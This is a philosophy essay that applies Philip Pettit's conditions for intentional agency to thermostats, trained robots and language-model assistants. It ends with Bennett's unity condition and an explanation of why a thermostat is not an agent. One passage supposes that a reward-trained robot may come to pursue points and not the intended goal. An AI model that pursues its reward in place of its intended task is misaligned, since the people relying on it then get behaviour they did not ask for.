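# Does a learned AI system satisfy Pettit's conditions for intentional agency?

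## The question and the notions it uses

A thermostat, a robot trained to tidy a room and an AI assistant that completes a software task all take in information and respond to it through an internal state. In an old-fashioned thermostat, the state is the bend of a metal strip, which curls as the room cools and closes a circuit that turns on the boiler. The robot's state is a pattern of numbers in a neural network, which turns each camera image into commands for the wheels and gripper until the socks are in the basket. The assistant, a program built around a language model, receives a bug report in English, opens files, edits the code, runs the tests, and tries something else if they fail.

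People often speak as if all three systems act for goals. They say that the thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "thinks" it is colder than that, and they say similar things, more seriously, about the robot and the assistant. Some of this talk is only a convenience, like saying that water seeks its own level. It is hard to tell when it becomes literal description.

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines an intentional agent, or agent for short, as a system that acts to bring about its goals in accordance with its representations of the world, and does so reliably across varied circumstances. His definition includes a simple imagined robot that stands fallen bottles upright, but not a thermostat. Somebody built Pettit's robot to pursue that goal. Engineers trained the tidying robot instead of writing goals or representations into it, so any it has came out of the training process.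 The same is true of the language model inside the assistant. Because no blueprint specifies the goals or representations of such systems, we have to examine them to find out whether they satisfy Pettit's conditions.

### Pettit's account and its purpose

Pettit, who holds posts at Princeton University and the Australian National University, set out the account in *The common mind* (1993), a book on psychology, society and politics. He wanted to distinguish thinking subjects, above all human beings, from other intentional systems, natural and artificial. To draw this distinction, he needed a notion of agency broad enough to include animals and machines.

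Pettit's later work applied the wide notion to groups. List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, argue that there really are group agents, such as corporations, over and above the individuals who compose them. Pettit defends the same view in two papers, from 2009 and 2014. Pauer-Studer (2016), in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, describes the strategy as first stating some general requirements of agency and then arguing that groups can meet them. This works only if the requirements don't mention brains or bodies. The example of an agent that motivates the 2011 book is a robot, as List later pointed out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*.

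The requirements must also be strict enough that not every crowd counts as an agent. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a child in danger in the water. They act together for a shared goal. But nothing about how the group is organised determines what it would have done if they had been hiking and had seen the child on a crumbling cliff edge, and Pettit doubts that there is an answer. A church or a company, by contrast, has procedures for working out what to do in a wide range of situations, most of which will never arise. There is therefore a fact about how it would act in them, though Pettit allows that this fact is somewhat indeterminate. He looks for this kind of organisation in an agent, and it shows in what a system would do as well as what it does.

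This history is an advantage when applying the account to AI, because Pettit did not design it to include or exclude trained networks. It also leaves a gap, because people adopted most of a company's procedures and can look them up, whereas researchers have to reconstruct a neural network's organisation from the outside or by probing its internals. Pettit has since returned to human beings. In *When Minds Converse* (2024), he tests the idea that conversation could explain the origins of what is distinctive in the human mind, as O'Madagain (2026) explains in *Philip Pettit's When Minds Converse*.

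### Belief, desire and aboutness

Pettit states his account in terms of beliefs and desires, and he uses both words more broadly than most people do. In the usual philosophical sense, to believe something is to take it to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives ordinary examples, such as believing that one has a head or that a coffee mug is on the desk. People can believe something without reflecting on it, and at any given moment they aren't thinking about most of what they believe.

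Desire is a little more contentious. Pettit's encyclopedia entry *Desire* (1998) discusses an account that defines desire by its function, which is to combine with belief to generate action. The definition doesn't require any particular feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on desire gives a more precise version, on which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Some philosophers object that this is too broad, because a person who judges an action to be good may also be disposed to do it, and judging an action good is not the same as wanting to do it. The objection has force for human psychology, but it matters less here because Pettit's conditions require only a state that functions as a desire. If a system acts to bring about a condition when it does not hold, that condition counts as a goal whether we call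 the system's state a desire or a judgment that the condition is good.

List uses the example of a cup of tea to show how belief and desire jointly explain an action. He believes that there is tea in the kitchen and desires to drink some, so he goes to the kitchen. Neither the belief nor the desire would explain this alone. Similarly, a person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. If she likes singing in the rain, she may leave it at home. An observer who sees only that she has left it at home cannot tell whether she expects sunshine or enjoys getting wet.

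Beliefs and desires can contribute to the same action, but they are usually distinguished by direction of fit, an idea that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and John Searle, among others. A belief is supposed to fit the world, and a desire is satisfied when the world comes to fit it. Suppose for now that the tidying robot has both. If one of its states registers a sock on the carpet when there is none, that state is mistaken. If its goal is a clear carpet and there is a sock on it, the goal is not mistaken, and the carpet has to change for the goal to be satisfied.

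States of both kinds are about something, a property philosophers call "intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about, or to represent, things and states of affairs. The "intentional" in "intentional agent" has this meaning, which differs from the everyday sense of "intention". Calling a system an intentional agent credits it with states that are about things, but does not imply that it deliberates or does things "on purpose" in the legal sense.

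Aboutness is an odd relation because a thought or feeling can be about something that doesn't exist, whereas a person can only kiss someone who does. A reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed, and a child can think about dinosaurs, which died out long before anyone could think about them. The same oddity arises with the robot when a dark patch of shadow sets off the state that socks normally set off. We could say that the robot has falsely represented a sock, or that the state represents dark patches and is correct in this case. Something has to make one description correct, and philosophers disagree about what it is.

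The remaining notion is functionalism, the doctrine that what makes a state a belief, a desire or a pain is the role it plays in the system, whatever it is made of. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) calls simplistic, is pain. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, and whoever is in pain tends to believe that their body has been harmed, to want the pain to stop, and to wince or moan unless a stronger desire prevents it. In humans, a certain kind of nerve activity may fill that role. On this view, if a silicon state in an android filled it, the android would be in pain too. Functionalism therefore removes one reason to deny that machines have beliefs and desires, which is the material they are made of, but it gives no reason to think that any particular machine has states in the right roles.

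Pauer-Studer does not accept that roles are enough. She grants that the functional model describes the mechanics of acting and can explain how a robot moves, but she denies that List and Pettit's robot is an agent in the full sense, or that anyone can ascribe beliefs and desires to it except as a metaphor. She argues that an agent has to be able to ask whether it has a reason to act on a desire, and that a robot merely responds to its program. This is plausible as a description of human agency, but it seems to rule out too much when used to argue that the robot has no beliefs at all. It is far from obvious that a cat asks itself whether it has reason to act on its desire for a fish, yet few people think that the cat wants the fish only metaphorically. Her requirement better suits what Pettit calls personal agency, the capacity to make commitments and answer for them.

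### What a learned system is

Engineers call the rule by which a system maps what it has observed to what it does a policy. In symbols,

aₜ = π(o₁, …, oₜ; θ),

where o₁ to oₜ are the observations up to time t (for the tidying robot, camera images), aₜ is the action at time t (a motor command), and θ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix which function π is. Often the function yields a probability for each possible action, and the system draws one at random according to those probabilities. A thermostat has a policy too: heating on below 19.5 degrees, off above 20.5, otherwise no change. Its parameters are two numbers that somebody chose. A large neural network has billions, and nobody chose them one by one. A procedure called training set them, by changing them over and over in whatever direction improved a score. The differences between the main kinds of training lie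 in the score.

In supervised learning, people supply example inputs with their correct outputs, and training reduces the difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones. Familiar examples are classifiers that recognise handwritten digits or name the objects in photographs. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, remark that such systems do not usually count as agents, since they take no actions beyond predicting and categorising. That is true of classifiers, but supervised learning can also train a policy by imitation. An engineer can record a person steering the robot around a room, then train the network with each camera image as the input and the person's next command as the correct output.

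Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it correct answers. The system acts, a program assigns a number called the reward, and training changes θ to raise the expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], over an episode of T steps. The tidying robot might receive one point for every object that lands in the basket. Chai and Railton's example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned to play chess and Go at championship level by playing against itself, and found entirely new moves. Its developers held that it improved as they removed human input.

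Language models are first trained to predict the next word. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be a word or a piece of one). Training lowers the sum of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty for a word is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 0.11 when p is 0.9. Formally, this is supervised learning, but the correct answers come from the text itself, so nobody has to label anything and the supply of examples is enormous.

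A model trained in this way only produces text. It becomes part of an assistant when other software carries out what the text specifies, such as opening a file or running a test, and feeds the result back to the model. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes such assistants as compound systems with the language model as the "executive center", which determines how the system makes decisions and when it uses its other parts. Developers also train such assistants extensively by reinforcement learning, so the software assistant has been through at least two of the three kinds of training.

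A system's training score does not establish what its goal is. The reward is a quantity in the training program, and the finished policy ordinarily runs without it. A robot that earned points for objects in a basket may have come to pursue a clear floor, a full basket, or points. It may also have learned habits that don't amount to a goal. All of these can produce the same behaviour in the training rooms and different behaviour only elsewhere, for instance in a room where the basket is already full.

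### "Agent" as an engineering term

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" for decades, but in a sense too broad to settle whether a system meets Pettit's conditions. List quotes the definition of AI in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook: "the study of agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". A percept is an input from a sensor. The thermostat receives one, the temperature, and performs an action when it switches on the boiler, so it is an agent in the textbook's sense. This broad definition is useful to engineers because it lets them study very different machines with the same tools.

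Commercial usage is no stricter. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, Facal (2026) notes that machines are increasingly called "autonomous agents" and "conversational agents". List argues for thinking of AI systems as intentional agents partly on the grounds that the relevant fields routinely view them as agents. This is weak support if those fields would also call a thermostat an agent. His case would then rest mainly on his other support, Daniel Dennett's test of whether treating a system as a rational agent helps to predict it.

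Chai and Railton prefer not to draw a line between agents and non-agents. They list seven capacities, including representation, goal-directedness, planning and learning, and give each system a profile showing how much of each it has. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps the room and checks the dust has a low profile, but they think it is enough to give the cleaner "some title to being an agent". Profiles are useful for comparing systems, and Pettit could accept most of what is in them. But he also wants to know what a system must have to be an agent at all, and profiles do not settle that. The opposite danger is to set the bar by the most familiar case, human intentional action. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have tended to start there, which makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms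 of agency.

Agency in Pettit's sense also requires less than some of the properties people associate with it. A system is conscious if it has experiences, and the definition of an agent does not mention experience. Moral responsibility requires more than intentional agency, and List allows that a system may be an intentional agent without being a moral one. Moral status concerns what others owe to a system for its own sake. List sees a possible case for a stronger moral status if artificial systems ever became conscious, but acting for goals does not require consciousness.

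## Pettit's conditions for being an agent

Pettit has stated his conditions in two main ways. In the 2011 book, he and List say that an agent must have states of certain kinds and a capacity to use them. In his 2009 paper, he describes a pattern in what an agent does and would do. Researchers who study a trained network need the first description to know what to look for and the second to tell whether they have found it.

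### The parts of an agent

*Can Groups Be Agents?* (Kang 2015) summarises the book's definition of an agent. An agent has representational states, which depict how things are in its environment, and motivational states, which specify how it requires things to be. It also has the capacity to process these states, and so intervenes suitably whenever the environment does not match a motivational state.

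List gives almost the same definition in his later paper, but he writes that an agent meets "at least" these conditions, which leaves room for others. Pauer-Studer takes List and Pettit to mean that the conditions are jointly sufficient, so any system that met all three would be an agent, whatever else it lacked. Her reading fits their use of the robot, because the robot has very little beyond what the three conditions require.

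The robot appears in the 2011 book and in Pettit's 2023 paper. Its goal is to have the objects on a table standing upright. Its receptors continually scan the glasses, cups and bottles on the table. When a bottle is lying on its side, the robot drives over, grasps it and levers it up, adjusting its movements to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction.

The capacity to process the states is easy to overlook because everything in the robot is already connected. A home computer might store a floor plan showing where every sock is and, in a separate file, a description of a tidy house. If no part of the computer ever compares the two files or acts on the difference, the computer isn't an agent, however accurate the floor plan. Pauer-Studer locates the robot's capacity in its program, which turns its motivational states into movements. If a trained policy has this capacity, it lies in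 the function that training produced.

### What makes a state a goal or a representation

Champagne (2014), reviewing the book, finds List and Pettit's definitions of the two kinds of state unhelpful. They call a state representational if it plays the role of depicting the world, and motivational if it plays the role of motivating action. Champagne has a point, because knowing that representations depict things doesn't help anyone decide whether a pattern of numbers in a network depicts anything. We can be more specific by using the robot example.

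If a bottle falls over, the robot sets it upright and then leaves it alone. If someone knocks the bottle over again, the robot comes back. Having the bottle upright is a goal because the robot acts in ways that tend to bring this about when the bottle isn't upright, and stops when it is. The robot also regularly wears down its tyres and slightly warms the room, but these effects aren't goals, because it does nothing to restore them if someone fits new tyres or opens a window.

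A representation has to vary with what it indicates and guide what the robot does. For example, some state of the robot has to be present when a bottle is lying on the left of the table and absent when none is. Dust on the robot's casing may vary quite accurately with how dusty the room is, but it isn't one of the robot's representations, because nothing the robot does depends on it. A timer that starts the wheels every ten minutes isn't one either, because it guides behaviour without registering anything about bottles. Pettit leaves open what form representations take, so they could be maps, sentences or patterns of numbers.

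The robot's mistakes are useful evidence of what guides its actions. Pettit notes that the robot may be wrong about where an object is under certain lighting. Suppose it then closes its gripper on empty air ten centimetres to the left of the bottle. If its internal state represented the bottle as being there, the mistake suggests that the state was guiding the grasp.

In his 2014 paper, Pettit places his robot in a kitchen. To see how goals and representations work together, suppose such a robot's job is to put dirty cups in the dishwasher. It registers a dirty cup by the kettle, drives there, grips the cup and loads it. If we move the cup to the windowsill without changing the goal, the robot should register the new position and drive there. If we leave the cup by the kettle but change the goal to, say, collecting cups on a tray, the state that registers the cup's position should now help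 guide a different journey. A state that worked only as a command to load the cup by the kettle could not be reused in this way.

Pettit allows that an agent may be so simple that it has only one goal, so being able to swap goals can't be a requirement. But researchers get much better evidence that a system has both a goal and representations when they can change each separately.

### Three demands of rationality

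List and Pettit also expect an agent to be rational to some extent. Kang lists three kinds of rationality standard from their book. Attitude-to-fact standards concern how well an agent's beliefs fit the world. Attitude-to-action standards require an agent to do what its beliefs and desires require or permit. Attitude-to-attitude standards require its beliefs to be consistent with each other and its desires to be possible to achieve together.

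All three conditions apply to the kitchen robot. If someone takes away the cup and the camera shows a bare counter, the robot should stop registering a cup there. It is fairer to ask whether its representations fit its evidence than whether they fit the facts, since the robot isn't at fault for missing a cup hidden behind a cereal box. If it registers a cup by the kettle, it should drive towards the kettle. It should not register the same cup as both on the counter and in the dishwasher, or aim both to keep the dishwasher empty and to fill it with cups.

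A system made of parts can easily become inconsistent. Champagne gives an example from the book, in which three people vote on whether to raise taxes, whether to cut spending, and whether to do at least one of the two. The first wants only to raise taxes, so she votes yes, no, yes. The second wants only to cut spending and votes no, yes, yes. The third wants neither and votes no every time. Each voter is consistent, but the majority is against raising taxes, against cutting spending, and in favour of doing at least one of them.

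List and Pettit devote a chapter to problems of this kind, but Kang observes that they write very little about how to meet the other two kinds of standard. This focus makes sense for committees, whose members can already see and act. But we can't assume that a trained network's representations fit the evidence or that its actions fit its representations.

Kang presents the standards as something an agent needs in addition to the three features. A reader might object that the two are not so separate, since a state that came and went regardless of the evidence would not be a representation. On this view, having the features already requires some rationality, and the standards measure how much more a system has. Champagne reports that List and Pettit ask only for "a modicum of rationality". People are agents even though they hold inconsistent beliefs and fail to do what they want to do.

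Champagne also objects to the emphasis on truth. He argues that some religious groups hold together well by disregarding evidence, so it seems wrong to treat accurate representation of the world as every agent's aim. But requiring beliefs to fit the evidence need not make truth an aim. A sect can be wrong about the age of the earth and survive for centuries, but it would have trouble pursuing any goal if it were regularly wrong about how many members it had or whether it had paid the rent. An agent's representations have to be reliable where its success depends on them. By the same reasoning, an AI system could have many false beliefs about history and still be an agent when it repairs software.

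### The pattern in behaviour

The 2009 paper describes agency by a purposive-representational pattern: behaviour, actual and possible, that promotes certain goals according to certain representations. The idea is easier to apply with some notation, which is not Pettit's. Let G be the goal, s a situation, r(s) the representation that the system forms in s, and b(s) what it does there. The system succeeds in s if

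1. r(s) is true of s, and
2. b(s) brings about G, given that r(s) is true.

It displays the pattern over a set N of situations if both hold for nearly every s in N.

When the lighting causes the robot to misjudge where the bottle is, r(s) is false, and Pettit calls the failure epistemic. The robot may also correctly register the position of a bottle at the edge of the table and still knock it to the floor, which Pettit calls a practical failure.

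N has to include situations that never arise. A clockwork toy might happen to make exactly the movements needed to right the three bottles on a table, and a film of it would look just like a film of the robot. But if one bottle had been ten centimetres further away, the robot would have driven further, while the toy would have gripped the air. Pettit makes the same point about groups. He borrows the term "kinematics" from decision theory for the way a group is disposed to update its attitudes as circumstances change. A group might not survive long enough to update them, but it must be able to. Similarly, a robot can have been an agent even if someone scraps it after its first bottle.

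No system succeeds everywhere, so Pettit requires reliability only when circumstances are normal "by independent criteria". The criteria must be independent because if normal conditions were simply those in which the robot succeeds, it would be perfectly reliable by definition, and so would any other object. We have to decide what is normal on other grounds, for example by specifying ordinary indoor light, a charged battery and bottles that are not at the edge of the table. Only failures in those conditions count against the robot.

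Pettit's requirement of systematic perturbability is that the pattern should fail because of identifiable interfering factors, and rarely at random. Consider two imaginary robots that each try to set 1,000 bottles upright and succeed with 900. The first robot fails in 95 of the 120 trials with glare or with a bottle near the edge, but in only 5 of the other 880, so its failure rate without interference is about 0.6 per cent. The second robot's failures have no known connection with light, position or anything else. If we leave out its trials with glare or a bottle near the edge, it still fails about 10 per cent of the time.

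Both robots score 90 per cent, but the goal of righting bottles explains the first robot's behaviour much better, because when that robot fails, we can usually identify what got in the way and predict that it would have succeeded otherwise. However, anyone who looks through enough factors after the event will find some that match the failures, even if those factors didn't cause them. An interfering factor should therefore also predict failures in trials that nobody used to identify it.

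### Coping with varied situations

A system could have few random failures because its situation rarely changes. Pettit therefore also requires contextual resilience, meaning that the pattern holds across varied situations. In his 2014 paper, he treats this as situational robustness.

The standard example of behaviour that lacks it is that of the Sphex wasp. A female paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. Every step seems to serve the goal of feeding her young. But if an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre did this to one wasp about forty times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in. Her response to this small change showed that she was following a fixed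 routine rather than flexibly pursuing a goal.

However, Fabre also tried the experiment on another colony, where the wasps pulled the cricket straight in after two or three disturbances. The usual lesson drawn from the wasp is sound, but the wasp may be a less clear case than philosophers have supposed. Finding out how resilient a system is requires varying its situation in several ways, because a single variation may mislead.

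Figures in John Conway's Game of Life, which Pettit also discusses, can be more fragile still. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Some figures seem to act with a purpose. One seven-cell figure, the eater, can destroy a small moving figure called a glider and regain its own shape a few steps later. But if the glider arrives along a slightly different path, the eater cannot adjust and may explode into debris.

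Pettit's 2023 paper adds the example of a sunflower, which reliably moves to keep facing the sun. Pettit thinks it implausible to call the sunflower an agent, even though it has something like a goal and copes with the sun's changing angle throughout the day. For Pettit, an agent must keep pursuing its goal when its circumstances change in ways that are "more significant, intuitively" than the sun's daily movement.

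That leaves a lot to intuition. A better measure is the number of independent respects in which the situation can vary while the system still finds a suitable response. Just counting situations wouldn't work, because the sun's angle can take indefinitely many values. The sunflower scores roughly one on this measure. The robot scores at least four, because Pettit lists size, shape, distance and direction. With only five values for each, there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and the robot has to drive, turn, grip and lift differently to handle them. A bee colony scores higher still. Pettit notes that colonies maintain themselves through changes in nesting sites, the kinds and distances of food, and the dangers they face.

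The third test, besides systematic perturbability and contextual resilience, is variable realization. It requires that the same representation or goal lead to the same behaviour even if different internal states embody it. This test matters most in the case of the thermostat.

### Behaviour rigged from outside

A system might display the pattern in every situation we tried and still not be an agent, because something else produced the pattern. Pettit excludes such cases, and two thought experiments show why.

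The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a marionette with a human-looking body, controlled by a distant computer. The computer receives signals about what is happening to the body and sends back commands that make it move as a normal person would. If someone throws a ball at its head, the body ducks, but nothing inside the body registers the ball or works out how to respond. If there is an agent here, it is the computer, or the computer and the body together.

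A robot whose policy runs on a server in another building can still qualify as an agent if we count the server as part of the system we are testing. The marionette would be a fair comparison if a human operator were secretly steering the robot.

Ned Block imagined a machine with no remote controller. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length and store them as a tree. Whenever a person types something, the machine follows the matching branch and prints the reply stored there. It could hold a good conversation, but only because the programmers had worked out every reply in advance.

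Engineers could in principle control a robot in the same way, with a stored action for every possible history of observations. If the robot can make b different observations at each step, the number of histories over T steps is

b + b² + … + b^T.

With 10 possible observations and 3 steps, this comes to 1,110. With 100 steps, it is more than 10¹⁰⁰, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nobody will build the complete tree, but it matters because it separates behaving like an agent from being organised like one, and philosophers disagree about whether behaviour could ever be enough for agency.

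For Pettit, an agent must be organised so that it registers its situation and adjusts its behaviour to suit its goals. In the tree, the response to a bottle on the left is independent of the response to a bottle on the right, so an engineer could delete one without changing the other. In the bottle-righting robot, the same receptors and steering procedure produce both responses. If they break, the robot will go wrong in many situations.

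A system shaped from outside by training can still meet this condition. Pettit writes that agents typically pursue their goals because something selected or designed them to do so. He excludes systems that an outsider controls while they act, and those whose every response an outsider settled beforehand. A trained network is far too small to contain anything like Block's complete tree, but it may have memorised its responses to some common situations. The same network could therefore resemble the tree on one task and the robot on another.

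### How much robustness is enough?

Pettit sets no threshold for how varied the situations must be or how often a system may fail. He doesn't need one to distinguish the robot from the sunflower, because they differ so much, but many trained systems will fall between them.

The lack of a sharp boundary between mechanisms and agents is not a serious objection by itself. Suppose a machine bolted to a table sets bottles of one size upright when they lie on a particular mark. Engineers then extend it to handle different distances, directions, sizes and shapes, until they have built Pettit's robot. It would be odd to insist that one of these improvements turned a mechanism into an agent. Similarly, no exact height makes a person tall, but we still know that some people are tall.

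Robustness is hard to compare across systems because it has at least two dimensions, reliability and range. Suppose one robot succeeds 99 per cent of the time in a single kitchen, and another succeeds 80 per cent of the time in a hundred kitchens. Pettit doesn't say how to weigh reliability against range, so we can't use his account to decide which robot comes closer to being an agent. The sensible course is to report reliability and range separately.

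We could also call the first robot an agent relative to its own kitchen. Pettit's remarks about groups suggest this approach, since he expects a group to adjust only within the range of situations it is organised to cope with. But if we may choose the range freely, almost anything will qualify. The sunflower will be an agent relative to changes in the sun's angle, and the wasp relative to burrows where nobody moves the cricket. To exclude them, the situations in the range must differ in several independent respects and require the system to vary its means of reaching the goal. Pettit therefore needs a minimum of this kind, though he need not give a number.

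Champagne thinks that List and Pettit already give complexity too much weight. He argues that if we treat a group as an agent in order to predict what it does, a simple group may serve just as well as a complex one, and that List and Pettit's preference for sophisticated groups should not become a "momentous threshold". The same objection could apply to the sunflower, which is easier to predict than the robot.

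We can predict the sunflower with one short rule about which way it will face. No equally short rule about wheel and lever movements covers what the robot does with every bottle it might meet, but we can easily predict this from its goal and representations. That is a reason to describe the robot, but not the sunflower, as an agent. Champagne is right that nothing momentous has to happen at the boundary between agents and other systems. If legislators ever attached legal duties to being an agent, they would have to choose a definite threshold to suit their own purposes.

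### A checklist for testing a system

Applied to a particular system, Pettit's conditions come down to nine questions:

1. Is there a condition that the system acts to bring about when it does not hold, and does it stop when the condition holds?
2. Does the system have internal states that come and go with features of its situation and guide its behaviour accordingly, even when they are mistaken?
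3. Does its behaviour depend on its goals and representations together, so that a change in either leads to a suitable change in what it does?
4. Do its representations fit its evidence, do its actions fit its goals and representations, and are these states mostly consistent with one another?
5. Which conditions are normal for the system, on grounds other than its success in them?
6. Do most of its failures have identifiable causes that also predict failures in new trials?
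7. Does it keep pursuing the goal when its situation varies in several independent respects, changing its means where necessary?
8. Would the same representation or goal lead to the same behaviour if a different internal state embodied it?
9. Does the system's own organisation produce the behaviour, without an outside controller or a separately stored response for each situation?

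## Why a thermostat is not an agent

An ordinary thermostat meets some of Pettit's conditions for agency. It acts to bring about a condition, a warm enough room, and stops when the condition holds. Its metal strip bends as the temperature falls, and the bend controls the heating even when it is misleading. For example, a hot lamp placed under the thermostat keeps the heating off in a cold room. Pettit nevertheless argued in his 2009 paper that a simple temperature controller lacks variable realization and is therefore not an agent.

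### Pettit's argument

Pettit's controller has one goal, to keep the temperature within a range, and one kind of representation, of how warm it is. He allows that it may pass the tests of systematic perturbability and contextual resilience. This is plausible. When a thermostat fails, we can usually find the lamp, the cut wire or the empty oil tank that caused the failure. It also keeps a room warm in mild weather and in frost, and whether the room is empty or full of guests. The argument against calling it an agent then runs as follows:

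1. In an agent, different internal states can embody the same representation or goal and still lead to the same behaviour.
2. In the controller, one simple mechanism does all the work. Whenever the controller registers a drop in temperature, the same kind of thing happens inside it and has the same effect on the heating.
3. So if we say that the heating came on because the controller registered a drop, we add nothing to an explanation that cites the mechanism.
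4. The controller is therefore not an agent.

The conclusion follows from steps 1 and 2 alone. Step 3 gives a reason to accept step 1, which would otherwise look arbitrary.

A woman who believes that her office is cold turns on the heater. She may have read the temperature off a thermometer, felt the cold in her fingers or heard about it from a colleague, and her brain is probably in a somewhat different state in each case. A neuroscientist who described only the brain states would give three separate explanations of her action and miss the belief they have in common. An engineer can describe only a thermostat's metal strip without missing anything similar.

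### What a higher-level state can explain

Pettit's idea that one explanation can add to another goes back to his work with the philosopher Frank Jackson around 1990. They asked how a state can help to explain an effect that a lower-level state already produces. Suppose that the water in a sealed glass flask boils and the flask cracks. We could explain the crack by citing the molecule that broke the first bond in the glass. But if that molecule had missed, another would have broken a bond soon afterwards. The boiling also helps to explain the crack because it ensures that some molecule will hit the glass hard enough, even though it exerts no force beyond that of the molecules.

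Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation, by analogy with a computer program. The program ensures that the machine will print the right total, although the circuits physically produce it. The woman's belief explains her behaviour in the same way. She will turn on the heater if she wants to be warm, whichever brain state embodies the belief.

On this account the lower-level state still does the producing. List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, go further. They reply to the argument that higher-level properties cannot be causes because the physical properties underneath are already doing all the causal work. In their view, a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect. Roughly, a state C makes a difference to an effect E if

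1. E occurs if C does, and
2. E would not occur if C did not.

If C is the exact state of the woman's brain when she turns on the heater, the first condition holds but the second probably fails. Had her brain not been in exactly that state, it would most likely have been in a very similar one that also embodied the belief that the office was cold, and she would still have turned on the heater. If C is instead the belief, the second condition holds, because without it she would have stayed in her chair. So the belief made the difference, rather than the exact brain state.

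List and Menzies call a causal relation of this kind realization-insensitive, because the effect would still occur if the cause were physically realized in a slightly different way. In a realization-sensitive relation, a small physical change would have removed the effect, so the lower-level state also makes a difference. List and Menzies conclude that no general principle settles whether a physical state excludes a higher-level one from being a cause. We have to look at the particular case, as Pettit does with the temperature controller.

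### Which level counts?

The metal strip now looks like a problem for Pettit. A one-gram strip contains roughly 10²² atoms, which are never in exactly the same arrangement twice. If the arrangement had been slightly different, the strip would still have bent far enough to close the circuit. Countless arrangements can therefore embody the thermostat's "registering a drop". By List and Menzies's conditions, no single one of them makes the difference to the boiler, so step 2 of the argument seems to be false.

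The state that makes the difference in a thermostat is the bend in its metal strip, which engineers can describe without mentioning goals or representations. The thermostat registers a drop in temperature exactly when the strip bends past the contact. Countless arrangements of atoms could produce that bend, so the bend explains something that no single arrangement explains. But that is no reason to think that "registering a drop" explains anything that the bend does not.

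An intentional explanation should be compared with its best non-intentional rival, which is rarely a description of atoms. A representation is variably realized, in the relevant sense, if no single non-intentional state is present whenever the system has that representation. On this reading, the thermostat fails the requirement of variable realization, as Pettit says it does.

We still need a way to tell a real mechanism from a list. If brain states n₁, n₂ and n₃ can each embody the belief that the office is cold, then the woman has the belief exactly when she is in the state "n₁ or n₂ or n₃". If any such list counts as a single state, nothing is ever variably realized.

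### Bennett's unity condition

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett considers a thermostat that we might describe as doing what it can to keep a room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. He doesn't think this description is silly. He contrasts the thermostat with Ned Block's example of a vending machine that sells a Coke for a dime in one state and for a nickel in another. Block calls the second state a low-level analogue of desiring a nickel. Bennett replies that the machine never does what it "thinks" will bring it a nickel, so, unlike the thermostat, it lacks even the outline of a belief and a desire leading to an action.

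A thermostat's switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70. This rule explains everything the thermostat does, so we don't need the more complex explanation that the thermostat aims to keep the room at 68 degrees.

Bennett therefore proposes the unity condition. We may explain a class of a system's behaviour by its beliefs and goals only if a single intentional account covers the whole class and no single mechanistic generalisation does. A generalisation is mechanistic if all the inputs belong to one sensory kind and all the outputs to one kind of movement. Inputs that differ only in a few parameters, such as distance and direction, still count as one kind.

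An animal looking for food meets the condition. It runs, dodges, climbs, digs, swims or keeps still in response to various sights, smells and sounds. Each of these inputs is evidence that the animal can do something to get food, and each movement is likely to get it food. We couldn't state either similarity by describing only the sensations or only the muscles. If we know that the animal wants food, we can predict that it will go after a rabbit, even if we don't know whether it will dig or run.

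This deals with the problem of lists. The sensory kinds in "a certain smell, or a certain rustle, or a certain patch of brown" belong together only because they are all evidence of a rabbit.

A chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue seems to want the fly and to think that flicking its tongue will get it. Suppose we then found a fairly simple causal link in which the fly's nearness triggers the flick and its location sets the direction. Bennett expects thoughtful people to react with "Oh, so that's all it was!" and to give up the intentional account. He takes this reaction as evidence for the unity condition.

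Donald Davidson objected that on this view an animal could lose its beliefs because a scientist discovered a mechanism. Bennett replied that if the chameleon works by a single mechanism, it never had beliefs about flies, whether or not anyone knows about the mechanism.

Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still be acting on beliefs and desires. Bennett replies by distinguishing two creatures that fit this description. One makes a single kind of movement in response to a single kind of stimulus, and he sees no strong intuitive support for crediting it with beliefs about flies. The other makes a single kind of movement in response to a wide variety of sensory clues. This creature does seem to pursue a goal, but it also meets the unity condition because its inputs are varied enough. The reply is good, because Peacocke's example seems to threaten the condition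 only if we ignore how the creature detects flies.

A more serious worry is that an account can be redundant without being false. "The glass contains water" adds little to "the glass contains H₂O", and both are true. Similarly, someone could say that the thermostat really does register a drop in temperature, and that this registering simply is the bending of the strip. Bennett argues against this by first asking why we are entitled to intentional explanations at all, when chemical explanations are more precise and rest on wider principles. It is no longer credible that thoughts move animals in ways chemistry cannot explain. We often don't know the chemistry, but Bennett thinks intentional explanations would be poorly defended if that were the best reason for using them. The remaining reason is that they group together behaviour that has no common chemical explanation, and a thermostat has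 no such behaviour to group.

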